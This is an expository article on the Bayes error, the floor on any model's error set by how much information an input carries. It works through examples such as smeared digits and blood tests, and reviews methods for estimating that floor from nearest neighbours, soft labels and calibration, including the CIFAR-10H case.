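# Limits on what any model can learn from information-poor inputs

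## What is the best score any model can reach from a given input?

A machine-learning model predicts something from an input, such as a scan, a recording or a table of figures. When the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer, no model can answer reliably from the input alone, however large it is or however long it is trained. Statisticians and information theorists have studied this limit since the middle of the twentieth century. It now matters in practice because researchers report that AI can extract information that people cannot from carbonised scrolls, retinal photographs, X-rays and brain recordings. Readers of such reports need to know how much information the input contained.

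Suppose a postal scanner photographs a handwritten digit whose ink has run, filling in the openings on the left that distinguish a 3 from an 8. If 60% of the writers whose envelopes produce exactly this picture meant a 3 and 40% meant an 8, a model that outputs "3" for this picture is wrong 40% of the time, and one that outputs "8" is wrong 60% of the time. No model can get its error rate on this picture below 40%, because the picture is the same every time and contains nothing to show which writers meant an 8.

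The picture is the *input*, and the digit the writer meant is the *target*. The *posterior probability* of an answer is its true probability given this input, so 0.6 for a 3 and 0.4 for an 8. The *prior* is what a person or a model knows or assumes about likely answers before seeing the input, such as how often 3s and 8s turn up in the post. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior of an answer is proportional to its prior multiplied by the chance that this answer would produce this input. If a 3 and an 8 are equally likely to smear into this picture, but 3s are nine times as common in the post, then the posterior for a 3 is 0.9. A model that answered 3 would be right nine times in ten on such pictures, but the smear would not help it choose between 3 and 8.

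Information outside the smear can also help a model. *Context* is everything that comes with the input and predicts the answer but isn't the evidence the model is claimed to use. For example, the name of the town next to the postcode may well settle whether the digit is a 3 or an 8, but a model that uses it is not reading the digit. A *shortcut* is a rule that uses context to predict the answer in the data at hand and fails when the context changes. If one sorting office handles most of the 8s and its scanner leaves a grey border, the rule "grey border means 8" works until the office replaces the scanner. *Leakage* is information about the test answers that reaches the model in training or evaluation but would not be available in use, such as a second, labelled photograph of a test envelope in the training data.

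### The Bayes error

The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach for a given input, target and population. We can derive it by finding the lowest possible error at each input value, then averaging over the population.

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and let *p* be the posterior probability of A for the input *x*. A model that outputs A is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and a model that outputs B is wrong with probability *p*. A model could also toss a weighted coin and output A with probability *q*, in which case its chance of error is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*. That expression is a straight line in *q*, so its lowest point lies at one of the ends, *q* = 0 or *q* = 1, and tossing a coin never beats choosing the likelier answer. The best possible error at *x* is therefore the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. (The coin must not carry information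 about the target that the input lacks, or it would amount to a second input.)

Averaging over inputs, as often as each occurs in the population, gives

$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min(p(x),\, 1-p(x))\big],$$

which is the form that Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, take as their starting point. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that 70% of the pictures in a stream of 3s and 8s are clear, with a posterior of 0.99 for the likelier digit, 20% are smudged, with a posterior of 0.8, and 10% are hopeless, with a posterior of 0.5. The Bayes error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.097, or 9.7%. Slightly more than half of those unavoidable errors come from the hopeless tenth. The figure is a long-run average, so on a test of a hundred pictures a lucky model might well make only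 six or seven mistakes.

With more than two answers the argument is the same. The best guess is the answer with the largest posterior, the chance of error is one minus that posterior, and the Bayes error is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_c\, p(c \mid x)\big].$$

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) uses this formula to alter data so that their Bayes error rises and models trained on them without permission perform poorly. In *BOLT*, Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) write the same quantity in terms of priors and likelihoods, as one minus the integral over all inputs of the largest product of the two. They note that the integral is hard to compute for high-dimensional inputs even when every probability in it is known. Usually the probabilities are unknown, and estimating the Bayes error from data is a separate problem.

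A pupil's answer can be ambiguous even when it is clearly legible. A pupil who understands squaring and one who thinks it means doubling will both write 4 for 2². *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) derives the minimum error rate for a program that must name the misconception behind a pupil's answer. Suppose *m* wrong rules all produce the answer and are equally probable, and the only other explanation is a careless slip, with posterior probability γ. The largest posterior is then the greater of γ and (1 − γ)/*m*. With three rules and a 10% chance of a slip, each rule has a posterior of 0.3, so any program that sees only this answer will name the wrong explanation at least 70% of the time.

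### Other scores, other floors

The *ceiling* is the best score that the information in the input allows, and it depends on which measure the tester chooses.

When the target is a number, testers often use squared error. If a model answers *a*, its expected squared error at a given input is the variance of the target at that input plus the squared distance between *a* and the target's mean at that input. The model controls only the distance, and it can bring that to zero by answering with the mean. So, as *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) puts it in more general terms, the best rule is the conditional mean and the floor is the expected conditional variance. This has an odd consequence. If a certain eye photograph belongs to a 40-year-old half the time and to a 60-year-old the other half, the best answer is 50, which is never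 right, and the floor is 100 squared years. (A similar averaging makes some reconstructed images look blurry.)

Log loss suits models that output a probability for every possible answer. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. The model's expected loss is the entropy of the true posterior, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, plus a term that is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The lowest expected log loss any model can reach is therefore the *conditional entropy*, the average entropy that remains once the input is known. For the smeared digit it is 0.97 bits. A model that gives "3" a probability of 99% is wrong 40% of the time, just like a model that gives it the true probability of 60%, but its average log loss is about 2.67 bits. A model can therefore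 reach the lowest possible error rate while its log loss is still far above the minimum.

Developers of language models closely track log loss, usually in the form of perplexity, which is the same measure on another scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the main phase of training as training a compressor of text or, equivalently, a predictor of it. The lowest log loss any model can reach is set by the uncertainty about the next piece of text given everything before it, and nobody knows how low that is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself raises. Older models were clearly above the floor, since newer ones have reached lower losses. OpenAI published the log loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code, and *Interpreting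 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These results don't show how far the newest models are from the floor.

### An example with two bell curves

The Bayes error can be calculated exactly for a simple enough population. One example is a blood test for two equally common groups of patients, healthy and ill. Within each group, the readings follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread, and the two means are two standard deviations apart. The healthy mean is at −1 and the ill mean is at +1 when readings are measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the means.

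The posterior probability of illness at a reading *x* is then 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*)). It is 0.5 at the midpoint, 0.88 at the ill group's mean and 0.98 at *x* = 2, so even a patient with the average reading for the ill group has a 12% chance of being healthy. The best rule is to diagnose illness above the midpoint and health below it. This rule misdiagnoses patients whose readings are more than one standard deviation from their own group's mean, toward the other group. In a normal distribution, 15.9% of readings fall in that range, so the Bayes error is 15.9%. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) gives the general formula, Q(√S), where S is the square of half the distance between the means, in standard deviations, and Q(*t*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*. In this example S = 1.

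Suppose each patient also has a second blood test, as good as the first and independent of it, meaning that within each group the error in one reading gives no information about the error in the other. Each patient is now a point on a plane. The group means are two units apart along each axis, so the straight-line distance between them is 2√2, or about 2.83. Half of that is √2, so S = 2 and the best error falls to Q(1.41), or 7.9%. With four such tests, it would be 2.3%.

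The benefit of a second test depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the first test's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example because both tests depend on what the patient ate for breakfast, S is only 1.33 and the floor is 12.4%. If the second reading is a copy of the first, the floor stays at 15.9%.

### Why processing cannot add information

Copying, sharpening, denoising or enlarging an input, or passing it through a neural network, cannot add information about the target. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, which concerns *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. If a procedure computes *z* from the input *x* and has no other access to the target *y*, then *z* has at most as much mutual information with *y* as *x* has. Turgeman and Tirer similarly prove that the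 best classifier that works on the processed input cannot make fewer errors than the best classifier that works on the raw input. This is because any classifier that works on *z* is also a classifier that works on *x*, with computing *z* as its first step.

Photo enhancement also follows this rule, although the enhanced picture can look more informative than the original. A program that turns the smeared digit into a crisp 3 draws the strokes using the smear and what it learned about the shapes of digits from its training data. In 40% of such cases, the writer still meant an 8. A program that also looked up the address could do better, but the address would then be part of the input.

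Engineers often clean up data before classifying it. This cannot lower the minimum error possible from that data, but it can help a classifier with limited training find the information that is there. Turgeman and Tirer studied a classifier that estimates the mean of each of two bell-shaped classes from labelled examples and assigns each new case to the nearer mean. This rule approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. They proved that for any finite number of examples, split equally between the classes, some preprocessing step lowers a close approximation to the classifier's error, and that software can learn this step from unlabelled data. They also added noise to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a neural network to classify the pictures with and without a denoising step. With more labelled photographs, the benefit of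 denoising grew at first and then shrank, as their theory predicts.

### From missing information to unavoidable errors

Bits are a less familiar currency than mistakes. An inequality that Robert Fano derived at MIT in the early 1950s converts one into the other. Let there be *M* possible answers, let P be the chance that a guess is wrong, and let H₂(P) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. Then

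$$\text{uncertainty left after the guess} \;\le\; H_2(P) + P \log_2(M-1).$$

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the inequality through two questions that someone who has heard the guess could ask to find the true answer. The first is whether the guess was right, and the reply gives at most H₂(P) bits, where P is the probability that the guess is wrong. The second is needed only if the guess was wrong, and asks which of the other *M* − 1 answers is true, which takes at most log₂(*M* − 1) bits to settle. By the data processing inequality, a guess computed from the input leaves at least as much uncertainty as the input itself, so P must be high when the input leaves a lot of uncertainty.

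Suppose each letter in a damaged inscription is one of 16, all equally likely. Before anyone looks, the uncertainty about each letter is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the surviving traces supply 2 bits, 2 bits of uncertainty remain. An error rate of 25% would account for only 0.81 + 0.98 = 1.79 bits, which is less than the remaining 2. At 29%, the sum is 0.87 + 1.13 = 2.00, so no person or model reading these traces can get the error rate below about 29%. Scarlett and Cevher also give a simpler version of the inequality, P ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ *M*, where I is the number of bits the guess conveys about the answer. Here it gives a slightly weaker bound of 25%, and it is useless when there are only two possible answers.

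The 29% error rate is attainable. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) writes the inequality as an exact maximum, which is reached when the most likely letter always has a posterior of 71% and the other fifteen share the rest equally. But 2 bits of uncertainty could also mean four equally likely letters, and then the best possible error rate is 75%. So Fano's inequality gives a guaranteed minimum, but the true floor can be much higher. For example, when a model tries to pick one person out of 1,024 from five yes-or-no answers, the simpler formula gives an error of at least 40%. But five answers can form only 32 patterns, so at most 32 of the 1,024 people can be named correctly, and the true floor is 96.9%.

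### Four causes of a poor score

A model may score badly because the input lacks the necessary information, the labels are unreliable, there are too few training examples, or the model is too weak or has too little computation. Only missing information limits every model, so a bad score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has reached that limit. The blood test example shows how the other three causes differ from missing information.

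Labels can distort estimates of the best possible score. If a careless clerk reverses one diagnosis in ten at random, the best rule for a single blood test, which is wrong about 15.9% of patients, appears to be wrong 22.7% of the time when measured against the clerk's records. Ushio and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the two classes do not overlap. The input then always determines the class, but the measured error still cannot fall below the rate of wrong labels. Labels can also mislead when the labellers saw something different from the model's input. The original CIFAR-10 labels in effect describe the photographs before the dataset's makers shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. For a later set of labels, CIFAR-10H, researchers showed people the shrunken pictures and collected about 50 judgements of each. Ushio and colleagues point out that if one treats the disagreement among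 these people as the uncertainty of the pictures, the resulting "Bayes error" is higher than the error rate of an actual neural network. People were evidently more uncertain about the shrunken pictures than the pictures warranted.

Having too few training examples can raise the error rate far more than a clerk's mistakes can. If each patient's record consists of 2,000 numbers, and the groups are exactly as far apart overall as in the single blood test, the Bayes error is still 15.9%. By Turgeman and Tirer's formula, their classifier has an error rate of about 38% after training on 100 patients from each group, and about 17% after training on 10,000 from each. Someone who saw only the 38% might wrongly conclude that the records contained almost no information about which group a patient belongs to.

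More examples also won't help a model that cannot express the right rule. A model that uses only the first of two independent blood tests cannot get below 15.9% error, while one that combines them can reach 7.9%. Limited computing power can also keep a model from the best score. A message encrypted with a public key is fully determined by the ciphertext and that key, so its conditional entropy is zero, but nobody without the private key can read it in any reasonable time. The measures in this section ignore such computational limits because, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out, Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

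Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, organize most of these causes around three rules: the best conceivable rule for the input, the best rule that the chosen type of model can express, and the rule that training produced. The errors of the best conceivable rule reflect *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness that remains even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. The gaps between the three rules reflect *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance about the best rule. Many authors equate "epistemic" with "reducible by more data", but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this. It describes a learner whose uncertainty would vanish if someone told it a single hidden fact. No amount of data from the learner's usual source contains that fact, but one example from elsewhere does. The grey border on the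 envelopes is a similar case. If every 8 in the training data has the border and no 3 has it, another million envelopes from the same offices will not show whether the border or the shape matters, but a single 3 with a grey border would. A score that has stopped improving with more data is therefore weak evidence that the input contains no more useful information.

### What moves the limit

The Bayes error belongs to a particular input, target and population, and a change in any of them changes it.

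A new sensor changes the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely once a second is available. On average, an additional measurement can only lower the floor or leave it unchanged, because the best rule can ignore it. An individual prediction can still become less certain. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property that seems, from its basic features, almost certain not to sell. Learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue moves the chance of a sale towards 50%. Extra features can also make a model harder to train, since it needs more examples to learn how to use them. In the case of the pupil who wrote 4, asking for 3² would show whether the pupil is doubling or squaring, because doubling gives 6 and squaring gives 9.

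The best possible score can be higher when the question is coarser. The smeared digit could be a 3 or an 8, but it is clearly not a 7. If the traces of a letter fit four equally likely consonants, a reader will name the wrong letter three times in four but will always know that it is not a vowel.

The lowest possible error also depends on the population, which is easy to overlook. On a hospital ward where ill patients outnumber healthy ones nine to one, the best cut-off for the single blood test shifts, because a doubtful reading more probably comes from someone who is ill. The Bayes error drops from 15.9% in the balanced population to 7.0%, although the test itself is no better. Calling everyone ill would give an error rate of only 10% on this ward, so the test removes three percentage points of error, compared with 34 in the balanced population. An error rate of 8% would be unremarkable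 on the ward, but no model with a single reading per patient can achieve it in the balanced population. A model that consistently did so must have had other information, such as a second measurement, helpful context or leaked answers. Ushio and colleagues recommend comparing models' scores with this limit because a model that beats it may have trained on the test set.

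## How is that limit estimated when the true probabilities are unknown?

A tester needs a value for the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, before comparing a model with it. The blood-test example specified both bell curves, so a formula could supply this value. But real datasets usually consist of inputs with one label each, such as scans marked "ill" or "healthy", and nobody knows the probability of illness for any particular scan.

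An upper bound on the Bayes error is easy to estimate. If a model gets 12% of new cases wrong, the Bayes error is at most about 12%. It is much harder to show how far below 12% it might be.

### Nearest neighbours

One of the oldest methods needs only labelled inputs and a way to measure the distance between them. It gives each input the label of the closest other input and counts how often that label is wrong. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out how this error rate relates to the Bayes error for unlimited data.

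Suppose that patients with a certain blood reading have probability *p* of being ill. With enough patients in the dataset, the nearest neighbour of any such patient has practically the same reading, so the neighbour is also ill with probability *p*. The two patients' labels then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.9, the neighbour's label is wrong 18% of the time, while the best classifier, which always answers "ill", is wrong 10% of the time. Averaging over all readings gives the Cover–Hart bounds for two classes, where E\* is the Bayes error and E_NN is the long-run nearest-neighbour error:

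$$E^* \;\le\; E_{NN} \;\le\; 2E^*(1-E^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad E^* \;\ge\; \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2E_{NN}}}{2}.$$

If the long-run nearest-neighbour error is 18%, the Bayes error is between (1 − √0.64)/2 = 10% and 18%. Both ends of this range are possible. The Bayes error is 10% if every input has a posterior of 0.9 for its likelier answer. It is 18% if both answers are equally likely for 36% of the inputs and the rest are certain, because then the best classifier and the nearest neighbour are both wrong on half of that 36% and right on all the other inputs.

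A vote among more neighbours narrows the range of possible Bayes errors. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) uses a lower bound on the Bayes error that divides the long-run error of a vote among *k* neighbours, with *k* above 2, by 1 + 1/√*k*. If a vote among 25 neighbours had a long-run error of 18%, the Bayes error would be at least 15%.

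These bounds hold for unlimited data, and *ProbabilityBench* (2026) notes that they are not confidence intervals for a finite sample. When data are scarce, a case's nearest neighbour may be quite different from it and have a quite different posterior. The measured error is then usually too high, and the "lower bound" calculated from it can exceed the true Bayes error.

This gets much worse as the number of features grows. If 1,000 points are spread evenly over a square, a smaller square with sides a tenth as long contains about ten of them. With ten features instead of two, a box must span 63% of each feature's range to contain about ten points, so even a point's nearest neighbours are not close to it. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. Compared pixel by pixel, a photograph of a dog on grass may well be closer to one of a frog on grass than to one of the same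 dog on a sofa.

### Distances between classes

Another family of methods measures how much the two classes overlap. For equally common classes, the Bayes error is (1 − V)/2, where V is the *total variation distance*, the largest possible difference between the two classes in the probability that an input falls in a given set. In the blood-test example, 84.1% of ill patients and 15.9% of healthy ones have readings above the midpoint. No other set of readings separates the groups better, so V is 0.683 and the Bayes error is 15.9%, as before. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues derive an equivalent identity and extend it to classes that are not equally common.

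V is about as hard to estimate as the Bayes error itself, so statisticians often use other distances that are easier to calculate but give only a range for the Bayes error. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, for example, is the integral of the square root of the product of the two class densities. For the blood test it is 0.607, which places the Bayes error between 10.2% and 30.3%. The true value, 15.9%, is within that range, but the range is too wide to show whether a model with 20% errors has much room to improve.

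The Henze–Penrose method avoids estimating densities. It joins all the data points into the shortest possible network without loops and counts the share of links that connect points of different classes. With unlimited data, this share equals the nearest-neighbour error, so a share of 18% again means a Bayes error between 10% and 18%. Some newer methods estimate the Bayes error itself instead of a range. Ushio and colleagues note in their review that one of these requires knowing upper and lower limits on the class densities, which is seldom practical.

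Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the outputs of any classifier, without measuring distances between inputs. For two classes, their bound is the error rate of a classifier that picks its answer at random, using those outputs as the probabilities. The bound is a useful target for training, but it can't show how much lower the Bayes error might be.

### How much data these methods need

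Wheat and colleagues tested such estimators on artificial two-class data, where they could measure the true Bayes error by applying the best possible rule to about a million points. The simplest of their four kinds of population had one round cluster per class. The hardest was a bull's-eye, in which one class formed the centre and the outer ring and the other formed a ring in between. They varied the true Bayes error from 1% to 49% by moving the classes closer together or further apart. For each setting, they ran every estimator on at least 2,500 simulated datasets, with between 500 and 2,500 examples per class and up to 30 features. Their modest target was for 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range less than five percentage points wide.

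Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall, but to meet the target on all four populations they needed 1,000 examples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. Accuracy also depended on the shape of the classes. With 2,500 examples per class, the best estimator met the target at ten features for the two round clusters. For the bull's-eye at 12 features, the best estimator's 95% range ran from 7.4 points too high to 7.3 points too low.

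Methods that first estimate each class's density did far worse. A common version places a small bell curve on every example and adds up the curves. On a population of five clusters with 2,500 examples per class, its typical error was about 1.6 percentage points with two features and 28 points with ten. It tended to underestimate the Bayes error because each example raises its own class's estimated density at the point where the method then checks that example.

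Some estimators converged to a wrong value, so more data did not remove their bias. Among the nearest-neighbour figures, the measured error itself was the most accurate with few features, but the lower bound was often the most accurate with many, presumably because distant neighbours had inflated the measured error. A tester with real data would not know which figure to use.

Every feature in these simulations helped to separate the classes. Real data often contain useless or redundant features, and removing them makes estimation easier. But discarding useful information raises the Bayes error, so the resulting estimate may be accurate for the reduced data but too high for the original data.

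### Artificial data with a known limit

One way around this is to build a population whose Bayes error is known. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, did this with *normalizing flows*, generative models that turn random numbers from a bell curve into images through reversible steps. Reversible steps lose no information, so the images have the same Bayes error as the random numbers, for which software can compute it efficiently. The researchers could also adjust a setting called the temperature to produce datasets that looked like standard benchmarks but had almost any Bayes error they chose. Of the leading classifiers they trained on such data, only some came very close to the limit.

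The computed figure is exact for the generated images. It applies to real photographs only if the generator reproduces how real classes overlap, and images can look realistic even when it doesn't. Ushio and colleagues add that the method needs too much memory to be practical for high-dimensional data.

*ProbabilityBench* also provides cases with exact probabilities, in artificial versions of peer review, credit risk and covert transfers. A model's expected accuracy, calculated from these probabilities, cannot exceed the best possible accuracy on the same inputs, but a model scored on one sampled outcome per input can exceed it by luck. For the blood test, the best rule is right 84.1% of the time in the long run, but its score on samples of 500 patients has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a score of 86% on such a sample is no reason to suspect cheating.

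### Soft labels

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error without using the inputs. They need a *soft label* for each input, which is a label given as a probability. For a question with two answers, where *p* is the probability of one of them, they average the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* over all inputs.

Suppose an expert who knows the true probabilities looks at five smudged digits and puts the chance of a 3 at 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. For each digit, the smaller of the chances that it is a 3 and that it isn't is 0.05, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, respectively. These add up to 0.8, so the estimated Bayes error is 0.8/5, or 16%.

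Five labels are too few for a reliable estimate, but Ishida and colleagues prove that an estimate from 10,000 such labels is within 0.7 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. This guarantee does not depend on the number of pixels, because the method uses only the labels. A hospital could therefore use it without releasing any scans. It could even use labels for its ill patients only, if it knew what share of all patients are ill. If that share is π and the soft label of an ill patient is *r*, the Bayes error is π × (1 − the average of max(0, 2 − 1/*r*) over ill patients).

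Ishida and colleagues put a trained network's output probabilities into the formula in place of the true ones. On artificial data with ordinary labels, the estimate was too low in three of four set-ups. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the smaller probability comes out too small.

### Votes from a few people

Another substitute is to ask several people to label each input and use the share of votes as the soft label. If the annotators' answers are independent draws from the true probabilities, the vote share is right on average, but the resulting estimate of the Bayes error is too low on average. For example, when a picture has a true probability of 0.5, any vote share above or below half gives an error estimate below 0.5, so the mistakes cannot cancel out.

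A picture with a true probability of 0.6 should contribute 0.4 to the average. With three annotators, the vote is unanimous 28% of the time and contributes 0. Otherwise it splits two to one and contributes 0.33, so the average contribution is 0.24. With one annotator, the contribution is always 0, so ordinary single labels would give a Bayes error of zero for any dataset. With 50 annotators, the average contribution is within 0.005 of 0.4.

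Ishida and colleagues found a way to remove the bias if the tester knows which answer is truly more likely for each picture. The tester averages the vote share of the less likely answer, even where that answer won the vote. Usually nobody knows this for certain, so the size of the bias matters.

Ushio and colleagues proved a much tighter bound on it. For a picture with true probability *q* and *m* votes, the bias is never upward, and its size is at most

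$$\frac{q(1-q)}{|2q-1|\,m}$$

or √(π/2*m*), whichever is smaller. A clear picture with *q* = 0.99 and 50 votes can lower its own contribution by no more than 0.0002. Only pictures near an even split can cause much trouble, and many datasets have few of them.

They applied the result to CIFAR-10, after merging its ten classes into animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10H provides about 50 votes on each of the 10,000 test photographs. Under Ishida and colleagues' bound, the bias could be as large as 0.557, which is uninformative because the Bayes error of a two-class problem cannot exceed 0.5. The new bound is 0.00276, or about 0.28 percentage points. This figure depends on the assumption that the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, the error rate of a leading neural network on the same task.

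When each item has only a few votes, the conclusion can depend on the choice of estimator. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) measures how close a classifier comes to the estimated limit on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people labelled with emotions. A score of 1 means that the classifier has reached the limit. For the same classifier error, the score ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on how the estimator handled the small number of votes and the noise in them. The lowest score implies that most of the classifier's errors are avoidable, while the highest implies that it has beaten the limit, which is impossible in the long run and indicates a faulty estimate.

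The same paper estimates the lowest possible error at 0.33% for detecting grief and 21.8% for detecting a neutral tone. Grief is rare in such comments, so a program that never reports it would seldom be wrong. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) therefore estimates the best achievable balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes so that the rare one counts equally. It also estimates the best achievable AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) extends the soft-label average to mistakes that are not equally bad. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best decision for a patient with a 20% chance of illness is to treat them as ill, and the average has to use the expected harm of that decision in place of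 the smaller probability.

### An estimate ten times too high

Averaging votes biases the estimate downward, yet the estimate from CIFAR-10H was far too high. *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2023) estimated the lowest possible error rate for distinguishing animals from vehicles at 0.50%. A Vision Transformer, a neural network that processes a picture as a grid of patches, had an error rate of 0.05% on that task.

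A model whose error is below the limit may have seen the test answers, and Ishida and colleagues at first suspected something like this. The Vision Transformer's error was below the estimated limit for all four ways they tried of merging the ten classes into two. The CIFAR-10 test set is known to contain copies and near-copies of training photographs, so they also tested the network on a version with the copies replaced, where it did slightly worse, and on a newly collected test set, where it did much worse. Some overfitting to the original test photographs may therefore have occurred. But the network's error was below the supposed limit even on the new photographs, so overfitting could not explain the whole gap.

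The better explanation is that the two sets of labels were made differently. Only the CIFAR-10H annotators had to name the object from the shrunken picture. The original CIFAR-10 labels came largely from the internet search terms, such as "frog", that had turned up the full-sized photographs, and people only removed mislabelled pictures afterwards. The network had learned from many examples how tiny pictures go with these original labels, so it could evidently predict them better than people could.

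Ishida and colleagues then scored the Vision Transformer against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes. If 80% of annotators call a picture an animal, even a network that always answers "animal" is wrong on 20% of such draws. The Vision Transformer's error was equal to the estimated limit or slightly above it, and they concluded that it had reached the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H or was about to. That conclusion is correct if the target is what a randomly chosen annotator will say, but the estimate doesn't give the limit for naming the object in the photograph, which must be at or below roughly 0.05%.

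They ran the same kind of test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, after collecting several votes for each test picture. They merged the ten types of clothing into two groups and estimated a limit of 3.48%. An ordinary network had an error of 3.85% against labels drawn from the votes, so it could still improve slightly, and nothing suggested that it had seen the test answers.

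### Why calibration is not enough

One could try to correct distorted soft labels by calibrating them against real outcomes. A forecast is *calibrated* if 70% of the cases it gives a 70% chance turn out positive, and likewise for every other percentage. Ushio and colleagues show that even calibrated forecasts can give a completely wrong limit. Suppose that half of all digits are 3s, half are 8s, and every one is perfectly legible. A forecaster who never looks at the digits and always gives a 50% chance of a 3 is perfectly calibrated, but the soft-label formula then returns a Bayes error of 50%, when the true value is zero.

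For a calibrated forecast, the formula gives the Bayes error of a classifier that uses only the forecast. By the data processing inequality, this error is at least as high as the Bayes error for the original input. So with plenty of data, a calibrated forecast gives an upper bound on the input's Bayes error, and the bound is close only if the forecast preserves nearly all the relevant information.

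Ishida and colleagues estimated this limit for peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, by calibrating each paper's average reviewer score against the final decision to accept or reject it. The estimated Bayes error was between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. Ushio and colleagues, who repeated the analysis with 32,829 papers, describe this quantity as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. That description seems too strong, because the calculation uses only the average score and so estimates how well anyone could predict the decision from that score alone. A program that also used the text of the papers and reviews might do better, and a correctly predicted decision can still be a bad one.

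Ushio and colleagues recommend *isotonic calibration*, which needs a soft label and one real outcome for each case. It sorts the cases by soft label, then replaces the labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that has the smallest squared error against the outcomes. Suppose six digits, sorted from least to most like a 3, turn out to be 8, 8, 3, 8, 3, 3. The third and fourth outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method pools them, making the new probabilities of a 3 equal to 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The estimated Bayes error is (0.5 + 0.5)/6, or 17%.

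With enough cases, this estimate approaches the true Bayes error, provided that the original soft labels are in the same order as the true probabilities. An expert can say 0.9 whenever the true probability is 0.7, as long as cases with a higher true probability always get a higher label. The forecaster who always says 50% fails this condition, because giving every digit the same label doesn't rank them. Random noise in the labels also disturbs the order, and the guarantee then includes an error term that is proportional to the noise and that more cases do not remove.

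On two-class CIFAR-10, isotonic calibration and several alternatives gave far more plausible estimates than people's raw votes. But the guarantee for isotonic calibration holds only if ranking the photographs by those votes gives the same order as ranking them by their true probabilities. This is questionable when a network can easily classify photographs that people find hard.

Since the true Bayes error of real data is unknown, Ushio and colleagues compared calibration methods with FeeBee, a test that Renggli and colleagues introduced in 2021. It replaces a known share of the labels with coin tosses, which changes the Bayes error by a predictable amount. If the original error is 10% and a fifth of the labels become coin tosses, the new error is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. The original error is unknown in practice, but it must lie between zero and the error of the best known model, so the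 new error has known limits too. The test penalizes estimates outside those limits, so lower scores are better. On Fashion-MNIST, isotonic calibration scored 0.0024 and beta calibration, which fits a curve with three adjustable numbers, scored 0.088. A method that sorts labels into bins scored 0.0025 with ten bins and 0.0083 with 25. The choice of calibration method can therefore change the estimate considerably, even when the votes are the same.

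### Human error as a stand-in for the limit

As a shortcut, many developers treat the error rate of people, preferably experts, as the limit. A person who answers from the input alone is a classifier, so people's long-run error rate is an upper bound on the Bayes error. It is close to the Bayes error only if people use nearly all of the relevant information in the input.

This is plausible for tasks such as reading clear handwriting or recognising everyday objects in sharp photographs, at which people are very good. It is much less plausible for blurry thumbnails. Jeong and colleagues extended the soft-label average to more than two classes, by averaging one minus the largest probability, and applied it to people's votes. For all ten classes, their estimates are about nine times the error rates of the best models they cite:

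| Task | Limit estimated from people's votes | Error of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 4.56% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 28.25% | 3.09% |

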